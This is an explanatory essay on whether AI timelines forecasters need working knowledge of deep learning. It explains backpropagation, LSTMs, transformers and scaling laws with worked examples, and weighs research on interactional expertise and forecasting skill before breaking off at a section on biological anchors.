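# Do forecasters of AI timelines need to understand deep learning?

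## AI timelines and the deep learning ideas in question

An AI timelines forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated level of capability or effect. Academics, company executives, professional forecasters and amateurs all make these forecasts. Some have spent years building neural networks, the software behind most recent progress in AI, while others follow the field from outside and could not describe how a neural network works.

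Suppose one person can code an LSTM, a type of neural network for text and other sequences, from memory. They give even odds that by 2035 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone that surveys call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A second person has an excellent record of forecasting elections, wars and prices but doesn't know what an LSTM is for, and they give even odds of HLMI by 2055. It is unclear whose date deserves more weight, or whether knowing how an LSTM works matters much.

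In the online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one participant gave little weight to an older set of estimates by superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments), partly because the forecasters "don't seem to know that much about AI". By contrast, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, worry that the 2,778 AI researchers they surveyed in October 2023 may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops.

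### What a timelines forecast states

Reducing a forecast to a single year, as people often do, loses most of its content. Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. He was forecasting when AI would at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date with equal chances of arrival before and after it, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability on each side, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. These figures are so far apart because the distribution has a long right tail, so AI could arrive decades after the 2030 median but only a few years before it.

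The essay's author has a later median, 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. That forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The two medians are eight years apart and the milestones differ slightly, but both forecasters take most of the same years seriously.

The choice of milestone can move the date much further than that. Grace and colleagues defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Each respondent gave three probabilities, each paired with a year. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and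 a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked some respondents about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Those answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

A gap of 69 years is very odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to economic deployment, which they say full automation requires in addition to capability. But the survey question on occupations, like the one on HLMI, asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out that only the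 HLMI question mentioned undisrupted science, and that the respondents who dated full automation had first considered several specific occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver.

Even the form of the question affects forecasts. In a survey of people who had recently published at leading AI venues, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away. The figure was 34 years among those who were given fixed years and asked for the probabilities.

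"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no single definition, so any forecast date for it should come with one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercially available system able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Because this definition excludes physical work and allows some failures and a high price, it is in most respects easier to meet than HLMI. The median forecast was nevertheless 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

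Those years are also conditional. The panel members first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert's probability was 80%. Someone who held exactly these views would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5). Their overall estimate would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which would be somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the experts' 75% year.

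Some forecasts are much earlier. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for HLMI among participants in its previous forecasting exercise, but it defines HLMI by cognitive tasks alone, so the term refers to a different milestone. Members of the same group moved their forecasts even earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. With AI at roughly that level, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Kokotajlo is a co-author, so the distribution in the Forethought essay no longer describes his view.

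Forecasters give different dates partly because they define their terms differently. Sarma and colleagues think this leaves a substantial part of the spread unexplained, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. If they are right, technical training alone does not settle the date. It could still improve a forecast, and judging whether it does requires some idea of what the training covers.

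### Gradient descent and backpropagation

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a computer runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new examples. This procedure is called gradient descent. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases.

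Backpropagation is the method that finds the slopes. Take a network with just two weights, one after the other:

h = w₁x  
ŷ = w₂h  
L = ½(ŷ − y)²

Here x is the input, h an intermediate value, ŷ the output, y the right answer and L the loss. Let x = 2, y = 5, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3. Then h = 1 and ŷ = 3, so the output is too low, and L = ½(−2)² = 2.

The chain rule of calculus gives the slopes, starting from the loss and going backwards:

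- The slope of L with respect to the output is ŷ − y = −2.
- The slope for w₂ is that number times h, so −2 × 1 = −2.
- The slope for the intermediate value h is −2 × w₂ = −6.
- The slope for w₁ is that number times x, so −6 × 2 = −12.

Both slopes are negative, so both weights should go up, and w₁ has six times as much effect as w₂. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ becomes 0.62 and w₂ becomes 3.02. The output rises to about 3.74 and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.79.

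The computer saved work by calculating the −2 at the output once and using it for both weights. At each layer of a deep network, it multiplies the slopes from the next layer by that layer's own, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every weight. The naive alternative is to nudge one weight, rerun the network to see how the loss changes, and repeat for every other weight, which is impractical with billions of them.

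Real networks also apply a simple nonlinear function after most layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new. The two-weight network above, for example, only multiplies x by w₁w₂, which a single weight could do. The nonlinear function adds one more factor to each chain-rule product, but the method is otherwise the same.

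For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the right answer at each point is the token that comes next. The model outputs a probability for every possible token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0.

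### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Backpropagation works for almost any arrangement of smooth operations. That arrangement is the network's architecture, the part of the subject where specialists most visibly know more than outsiders.

A convolutional network, a design suited to images, slides a small grid of weights, say three by three, across the picture, multiplying and adding at each position. The same nine weights might pick out a vertical edge in the top left corner and in the bottom right, so the network doesn't have to learn about edges separately for each location. By contrast, a single unit connected to every pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 image would need a million weights. Later layers apply the same operation to the outputs of earlier ones, combining edges into corners, textures and then whole objects. The design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means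 the same thing wherever it occurs. These assumptions fit photographs well but text less well, because a word may depend on another one several pages back.

A recurrent network handles a sequence by keeping a running summary, the hidden state, and updating it at every step:

h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

Here x_t is the current token as a list of numbers, h_(t−1) is the summary of everything before it, W and U are tables of weights, and f is a nonlinear function. The network uses the same W and U at every step, so it can process a sequence of any length.

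Training such a network on long sequences is hard. Suppose the hundredth word depends on the first, as a verb may depend on a distant subject. To learn the connection, backpropagation has to carry the error at step 100 back through about a hundred updates, and each update multiplies it by the slope of f and by W. If the combined factor is 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the error signal to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size. The network is capable of carrying the information forward, but the gradient is too small for it to learn to do so. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000 times, and the weights change erratically. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

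The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, deals with the vanishing gradient by adding a second store of information, the cell state. In the now standard version the update is:

cell_t = forget_t × cell_(t−1) + input_t × candidate_t  
h_t = output_t × tanh(cell_t)

At each step, the network uses the current token and the previous hidden state to compute the candidate, which is new information, and the three gates (forget, input and output), which are numbers between 0 and 1. The function tanh maps its input to a value between −1 and 1. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the cell state passes through a step almost unchanged.

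Unlike the plain recurrent network, an LSTM carries old information forward by multiplying it by a forget gate that the network controls, with no W or squeezing function on that path. If the forget gate stays at 0.99 for a hundred steps, the gradient along the path shrinks to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its original size, compared with 0.00003 in the plain network example. An LSTM can therefore learn much longer dependencies. It still has to fit everything it will later need into a fixed amount of memory and process the sequence in order.

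### Self-attention and the transformer

Self-attention drops the running summary. Each position in the sequence draws information directly from the other positions, with weights that depend on how relevant each one is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes the information sought for that token, the key describes the information available from it, and the value is the content passed on. The tables Q, K and V stack these lists for the whole sequence, and d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ contains a score for how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

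In the phrase "muddy river bank", the word "bank" could concern water or money. Suppose that d = 4, the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "muddy", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "river" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "bank". Multiplying the query by each key, number by number, and adding up the products gives matches of 2, 4 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 1, 2 and 0. Softmax raises e to each of these and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.

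Each word also has a value, which in this example is a list of two numbers, the first tracking water and the second money. The values are (2, 0) for "muddy", (4, 0) for "river" and (2, 2) for "bank", and their weighted sum is about (3.33, 0.18). The input for "bank" balanced water and money evenly, but the output at its position is nearly all water. In a real model, the lists are far longer, training sets the numbers in them, and few of those numbers have a meaning anyone can name.

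Dividing by √d keeps the matches from growing too large. Longer lists tend to give larger matches, and very large matches would put nearly all the weight on one position and leave almost no gradient for the rest.

The transformer is an architecture that moves information between positions mainly through self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced it in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, then applies a small ordinary network to each position separately. Attention alone would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words, so the model's designers supply information about word order separately.

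The transformer's great practical advantage is that it can process every position in a training text at once. A plain recurrent network must compute each hidden state from the previous one, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available. Because the whole text is available during training, a transformer layer can compute the queries, keys and values for all 1,000 positions at once, then match all the queries with the keys in one large matrix multiplication. Only the layers, of which there may be a few dozen, have to run in sequence. A mask sets the weight on later positions to zero so that the model can't copy the next token instead of predicting it. One pass over the text therefore trains the model on 1,000 predictions, using chips built for this kind of bulk multiplication.

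The transformer's advantage over the LSTM mostly disappears when a trained model writes new text, because each new token depends on the one before and the transformer also has to produce them one at a time. Attention compares every position with every other, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. An LSTM does the same amount of computation for each new token, however long the text already is.

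An LSTM expert and a transformer expert therefore know about different bottlenecks. The change from LSTMs to transformers matters to forecasters because it raised what a given amount of computing could achieve, by a factor that researchers have tried to measure. It also matters because theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* bases its case for early dates largely on the transformer and suggests that AI may need no other breakthrough.

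### Parameters, data, computing power and scaling laws

Many timelines forecasts barely mention architecture. They work with quantities that can be counted. The parameters are the adjustable numbers of a model, mostly the weights, and N stands for how many there are. The training tokens, D, are the amount of text and other data that the model processes in training. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations. For an ordinary transformer a good approximation is:

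C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from the procedure above. For each token, the forward pass uses two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses four more, two to calculate the weight's own slope and two to calculate the slope passed back to the previous layer, as happened with w₂ in the example. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

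Parameter counts can be misleading, because some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google's description of its Gemma 4 family of open models, lists a version with 25.2 billion parameters, of which only about 4 billion are active at a time. For such a model, N in the formula should be the number of active parameters.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data and compute. A common form is:

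L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Researchers train many small models, measure the loss of each, and choose the constants that fit best. DeepMind researchers who did this in 2022 estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. On those figures, each halving of the size penalty takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and each halving of the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens.

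With a scaling law, a forecaster who expects companies to have a hundred times more compute in some future year can estimate the resulting loss without knowing what a query or a forget gate is. But loss is an average over next-token predictions. The formula has no term for whether a model can do a surgeon's job or an AI researcher's, so the forecaster has to connect loss to those abilities in some other way. The formula's constants also apply only to one architecture, one kind of data and one training method, and a better method changes them.

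The formula summarises experiments, and nobody has derived it from a settled theory of why deep learning works. *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* argues that this is true across the field, where people who design and deploy these models have useful ideas and rules of thumb, but the mathematical explanation of why the models work so well lags far behind. Someone could therefore write an LSTM from memory without knowing why it does as well as it does, or how well a larger one would do.

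### The architectures of 2026

The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their architecture. Most models with public designs are transformers, often with a mixture of experts, but several developers now combine attention with recurrent layers. IBM's *Hybrid thinking* describes one example, Granite 4.0. Most of its layers are state-space layers, which update a running summary token by token, and an occasional layer uses attention.

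Designers mix the two kinds of layer because attention takes a lot of memory and computation on long texts. IBM reports memory savings of up to 70%, and says that earlier models built from state-space layers alone handled very long inputs well but did worse than transformers at tasks such as reasoning from a few examples. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that this model, with 3 trillion parameters, accepts a million tokens at once. Full attention over that many tokens requires on the order of a trillion comparisons in each attention operation. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites a series of designs that try to avoid this computation, among them Kimi Linear, also from Moonshot AI.

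These newer recurrent layers also avoid the training bottleneck of the older ones. They leave out the nonlinear function f between one state and the next, so each update only scales the old state and adds something to it. A computer can merge a run of such updates into one without having the starting state, much as one can add up a column of figures in separate blocks. It can therefore process many parts of a training text at the same time. Plain recurrent networks and classic LSTMs do have to train step by step, but someone who learned in 2018 that this was true of all recurrent networks, and learned nothing newer, would misjudge the hybrids.

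The LSTM has not quite disappeared. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which covered 102 language models as of September 2026, includes xLSTM, a modernised version with 7 billion parameters. The largest model in the collection, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many.

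## What counts as working knowledge, and what makes a forecast credible

People who say forecasters should know the basics of deep learning could mean anything from recognising the word "transformer" to having trained one. There are at least five levels of familiarity, each with a question the reader can try.

| Level | Test question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the terms | Which of these is an architecture: backpropagation, LSTM or scaling law? | LSTM. Backpropagation is a way to calculate slopes, and a scaling law is a fitted formula. |
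| Explaining them | Why can a transformer train on every position in a text at once, when a classic LSTM cannot? | Each LSTM state depends on the one before it. Attention needs no running summary, and the whole text is available from the start. |
| Implementing them | You remove the mask from a transformer and train it again. What happens to its training loss, and to the text it writes? | The loss falls close to zero, because the model can copy the next token. The text is poor, because when the model writes there is no next token to copy. |
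| Doing research with them | A new kind of attention beats the usual kind at 100 million parameters. How would you find out whether it still does at 100 billion? | Train both at several sizes, tune both with equal care and compare the curves, since a gain at one size can vanish at another. |
| Knowing unpublished frontier results | By how much did a leading laboratory's last big training run miss its predicted loss? | Only a few people inside that laboratory know. |

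Working knowledge of a technique means being able to explain how it works, use it and predict what changing it would do. A forecaster therefore has working knowledge only if they give good answers to the questions on explaining and implementing.

People don't always acquire these abilities in order. Modern software calculates gradients automatically, so an engineer can train a transformer without being able to derive backpropagation. A laboratory's chief executive may know how an unpublished training run went but be unable to write the code for it.

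### Talking about the work and doing it

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s, he went to nearly all of their conferences for about ten years. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he found that he could discuss the physics competently with them over lunch.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes interactional expertise, which is command of a field's language, from contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work itself. People gain interactional expertise through long conversation with specialists, and it includes much that nobody writes down. Managers of large technical projects and reviewers of grant applications depend on it because they rarely do the work they judge.

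Collins and Evans also make the much bolder conjecture that a person with enough interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They say this may be wrong. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, imagines someone, blind and in a wheelchair from birth, who talks with tennis players for years and comes to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player does.

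An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish better illustrates what interactional expertise is good for. Barish directed LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors with four-kilometre arms. He told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and that the hundredfold increase in length would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the "power-recycled" configuration, which the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he expected this to be a hard engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle.

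Collins had found the weak step in an inference from a small machine to a large one. AI forecasters make a similar inference when they extend a curve from small models to bigger ones, and a well-informed outsider could ask them the same sort of question. Collins did not think the exchange entitled him to a say in LIGO's design, which he left to the physicists who would be held responsible for it.

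Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the imitation game. A judge from some group questions a member of that group and an outsider pretending to be a member, then tries to tell them apart by their answers. In Collins's first test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field answered. Nine more specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. The rules helped him somewhat, since they banned mathematical questions and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style.

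*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) reports a more elaborate test from 2015, when Collins had much less contact with the field. Nine people answered eight new questions, and four gravitational-wave physicists marked each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32. Three specialists averaged 27, and Collins scored 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' own department averaged 19, not much better than the average of 17 for two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The highest scorer of those three had relied on seminars, papers read for review committees and magazine articles.

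The sample is tiny, and its main subject also invented the theory. Still, the large gap between Collins and the astronomers suggests that general scientific training is a poor substitute for contact with the specific field. A physicist who follows AI in the news may have less of an advantage over an equally attentive historian than either would expect.

Two other social scientists, who did not know Collins's work on the subject, also marked the answers. They gave every group between 17 and 20, with Collins at the top. If readers of AI forecasts are no better at judging expertise, they can't tell from how technical a forecaster sounds whether that forecaster understands neural networks.

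Experiments with larger groups give the idea some support. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, most of whom have little contact with the blind. Collins and his colleagues ran imitation games in which blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, by 86% to 13%.

*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) points out that the analysis of those games treated the data as independent, even though some people had played several roles. In the paper's own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described how they cross a street, once truthfully and once as if they belonged to the other group. Then 221 judges assessed the descriptions one at a time. Blind judges were fairly good at spotting sighted pretenders, with a sensitivity of 0.94 on a scale where 0 is guessing. Sighted judges also spotted blind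 pretenders, with a sensitivity of 0.67, although the researchers had predicted that they would do no better than chance. The judges couldn't ask questions, so this was a narrower test than the original, but it suggests that a lifetime of immersion can still leave detectable gaps.

Ribeiro and Lima object that deep understanding always rests on practice, and that the game mainly measures how well judges think of revealing questions. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept that the judge's skill affects the result, but reply that a pretender still has to get convincing answers from somewhere. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, think the test is too strict, because an outsider may be valuable for not sounding like everyone else in the field. Collins and Evans say they never required anyone to pass it, but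 they do want some minimum, such as a long time spent in conversation with the core specialists and the ability to tell which publications those specialists take seriously.

Passing the imitation game doesn't show much about whether someone can forecast well, because a contestant passes by giving the answers specialists would give. If the specialists are wrong about the future, the contestant will be wrong too.

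### Forecasting as a separate skill

Forecasters who know the same amount about a subject can still differ in accuracy. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament with hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the organisers measured accuracy with the original Brier score. For each possible outcome, they squared the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), then added up the squares, so lower scores are better.

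Suppose two people can each pick out events that happen 80% of the time. One forecasts 80% every time. When the event happens, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and when it doesn't, the score is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The long-run average is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. The other person has the same information but forecasts 99% every time, and averages about 0.39, a worse score. Learning more about the subject would not correct that overconfidence unless it also changed how the person turns evidence into a probability.

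Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who led the tournament's winning team with Barbara Mellers, had earlier spent about 20 years testing experts' forecasts about politics and economics. According to a summary of his book, *Expert Political Judgment*, he typically offered three possible outcomes, and each expert divided ten points among them by how likely each seemed. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or that economic growth would fall below, within or above a stated range.

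*The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019) reports a total of 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years in their specialities, while *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) counts about 29,000 predictions. The figures are consistent if most predictions had three outcomes, each with its own probability.

The experts did badly on the whole. CXO Advisory, which reviews research for investors, reports that experts forecasting in their own field did about as well as "dilettantes", who were sophisticated professionals but not specialists in the subject. The experts were also more inclined to overestimate the chance of rare events. Both groups did better than undergraduates, so the benefit of extra expertise seems to shrink quickly after a certain point. People who did well on short-term questions also tended to do well on long-term questions and on questions outside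 their own field, as one would expect if forecasting skill is partly independent of the subject.

Tetlock also found that forecasters' foresight depended on their style of thinking. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the "foxes", who drew on many ideas and often said "maybe", had modest but real foresight. The "hedgehogs", who organised their forecasts around one big idea, had much less foresight than they believed.

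The results from political forecasting do not show that AI forecasters can do without technical knowledge. The dilettantes were well informed, and their counterpart in AI is something like an economist who reads the main papers or a biologist who uses the models daily. Someone who has never heard of a scaling law is closer to the undergraduates. It is also unclear how far these results apply to AI, where some quantities, such as training loss, follow fairly regular curves.

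### Whether building networks trains the right intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, gives two conditions for trusting professional intuition, such as the feel for where the field is going that an engineer might claim from years of building models. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions despite coming from opposing traditions, one impressed by professional intuition and the other by its failures. Medicine and firefighting meet the conditions fairly well, but long-term political forecasting doesn't, because its outcomes are close to unpredictable.

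Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

Experience can help people forecast next month's training run because loss usually falls along a smooth curve, sudden failures often have recognisable causes, and the result arrives within days or weeks. An engineer who trains small models may see several outcomes a week and will soon have seen hundreds. If that engineer looks at a loss curve and says the learning rate is too high, it is sensible to listen even if they can't explain why.

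The engineer's intuition about what a finished model will be able to do is less reliable. A new model's abilities depend on more than its loss, and an engineer may see only a few major releases a year. Even so, someone who writes down predictions before each release can learn from the results.

Forecasters can't get such practice at predicting the date of AGI. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so there are no past cases to learn the cues from, and a forecast for 2040 may not be clearly resolved for 14 years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated. Ten thousand hours of training models don't change this, because they give an engineer practice at a different task.

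Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but people can also forecast by explicit reasoning. An engineer who says "it feels like 2031" deserves little extra weight for having built networks. But if the engineer explains that a particular training method has stopped yielding gains, and what that would imply for progress over the next two years, other people can examine the argument. The engineer may well have noticed the problem because of their experience building networks.

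### Three senses of "credible"

Arguments about who may forecast AI often go wrong because "credible" has several meanings.

A forecast may be credible because it is likely to be accurate. Giving such a forecast requires little knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows which forecasting panel to trust can copy its median date and be exactly as likely to be right as the panel, even if they don't know what a transformer is. The panel itself still needed knowledge of the subject to produce that date.

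A forecast may also be credible because it is well reasoned. The forecaster states the milestone, gives the evidence and shows how it leads to the probabilities, so that a critic can find the step they disagree with. The knowledge required depends on the steps. A forecaster who argues from the growth of spending on chips needs to know about prices, investment and the effect of computing power on performance, but not what a query or a key is in a transformer. One who claims that attention will require too much computation on long texts needs to understand attention and the recent attempts to reduce that computation. Good reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a forecast to turn out right.

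Finally, a forecaster may be credible as a critic, someone competent to rebut other people's arguments. What the forecaster has to know then depends on the argument. Suppose someone argues that models containing recurrent layers will never make good use of modern chips, because those layers must train one token at a time. To answer, the forecaster has to know that newer recurrent layers don't have this restriction, and a good record of forecasting elections won't help with that. But if the argument is that power stations will take too long to build, an energy analyst is better qualified to reply than a machine learning specialist.

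These differences matter for the demand that forecasters know the technical basics. The participant in the online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* who gave little weight to superforecasters came close to making it. As a general argument, it might run like this:

1. The date of advanced AI depends on what current methods, or their successors, can do.
2. A person who can't explain those methods can't judge what they can do.
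3. Therefore that person's date deserves little or no weight.

The first premise is true but incomplete, since the date also depends on money, chips, electricity and law. The second is partly right. Collins's results suggest that people without close contact with a field, even scientists, give unconvincing answers to technical questions about it. But the results also suggest that a forecaster who can explain and discuss the methods can make many judgements without having built anything.

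The conclusion does not follow, because someone who can't judge the methods can still use measured trends, consult people who understand the methods, and combine the results more skillfully than the specialists would. The argument is much stronger as a rule about rebutting technical arguments. A person who can't explain self-attention shouldn't expect anyone to accept their refutation of an argument about self-attention.

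Forecasting skill may carry over between subjects, but technical knowledge still matters. The IARPA tournament mostly used questions that resolved within a year, and Tetlock's experts answered questions about politics and economics, so neither study shows that the skill extends to predicting a technology's arrival decades away. The undergraduates' poor results also show that forecasters need some knowledge to work with. Forecasters' record on AI questions is better evidence than either study of whether their skill carries over to AI.

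### Three hard cases

**An engineer who has never read a scaling-law paper** but trains language models for a living would answer the implementation question in the table without hesitation. This engineer has contributory expertise by any standard and is well placed to rebut mistaken claims about how the models work.

Engineers whose training runs have all been of similar size are weak at long extrapolations. With the scaling-law constants from 2022, a hundredfold increase in training compute, split into ten times the parameters and ten times the data, multiplies the loss due to limited model size by 10^(−0.34), or about 0.46, and the loss due to limited data by 10^(−0.28), or about 0.52. So a hundred times the compute removes roughly half of the loss that more parameters and data could ever remove. These engineers could not get this figure from experience. They can learn the formula in an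 afternoon, but until they do, they should be modest about dates that depend on computing power.

If an economist knows the scaling literature but cannot derive backpropagation, that gap hardly matters for a forecast from compute. The economist can use the 6 in C ≈ 6ND without being able to derive it, and probably knows more about money and adoption than the engineer does.

A bigger danger is that the economist has learned everything from papers. Collins calls this primary source knowledge, and he thinks it falls well short of interactional expertise because readers can't tell from a paper how far specialists trust it. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published evidence that bursts of gamma rays coincided with gravitational waves he believed he had detected years before. Collins asked specialists about the paper and found that nobody else had read it. They had stopped believing Weber, but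 to an outsider the paper looked as if it might win a Nobel prize.

The scaling constants are a less extreme case. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI found that the 2022 fit did not match data they had recovered from the paper's own charts. They estimated the data exponent at about 0.37 instead of 0.28, which means that halving the data penalty takes fewer than 7 times as many tokens, not 12. An economist who had read only the original paper would have had no reason to doubt the fit, and regular conversation with people who train models would help more than a course in calculus.

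A specialist in recurrent networks who stopped reading papers after 2015 could have answered a research question that year about the leading language architectures, since the transformer was still two years away. Today they can still derive backpropagation and explain vanishing gradients, but they might fail the table's question about how transformers train, which many students could answer. For a forecast based on current trends, the economist would be a better choice for a critic than this specialist.

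Outdated knowledge can be worse than a gap, because the person doesn't notice that it's outdated. In Collins's 2015 test, one question was why a future detector should be underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by moving air, so when he marked the specialists' answers, he believed they were wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the effect of air was small and that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem.

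Collins thought that a few conversations could fix technical gaps like this one. He was more troubled by no longer knowing whom to take seriously. Of the 45 people whose emails he saved in the two days after the first detection of gravitational waves, he knew only about 20, and he guessed that a few years earlier he would have known 40. The recurrent-network specialist is in much the same position. They could probably learn self-attention in a week, but they would need far longer to learn whose claims about the next architecture to believe.

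## Which parts of a forecast depend on knowledge of architectures

Outdated knowledge would hurt the recurrent-network specialist's forecast more under some forecasting methods than others. Many prominent AI timelines forecasts calculate the date from several inputs, only some of which concern deep learning.

Most of these calculations use effective compute, which combines training compute with the gains from better algorithms. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

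### A worked example

Suppose that advanced AI requires a million times more effective compute than today's largest training run. Physical compute grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive every year, so effective compute grows 12-fold. The wait in years is

t = log R / log(c × a)

where R is the required multiple, c the yearly growth in physical compute and a the yearly gain from algorithms. Here t = 6/1.08, or about 5.6 years. The numbers are illustrative, and so are the variations below.

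| Assumptions | Wait |
|---|---|
| R = 10⁶, c = 4, a = 3 | 5.6 years |
| Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold | 8.4 years |
| The requirement is 10³ instead of 10⁶ | 2.8 years |
| The requirement is 10⁹ instead of 10⁶ | 8.3 years |
| Compute growth falls to twofold a year after two years | 6.9 years |
| After three years, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so a rises from 3 to 9 | 4.8 years |

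Because the formula uses logarithms, a thousandfold mistake about the requirement moves the date by less than three years. An apparently modest mistake about how fast algorithms improve moves it just as far, since the error compounds every year. Slower algorithmic progress also increases the effect of a mistake about the requirement. If algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year, a requirement of 10³ takes 4.2 years to meet and one of 10⁹ takes 12.6.

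### Biological anchors

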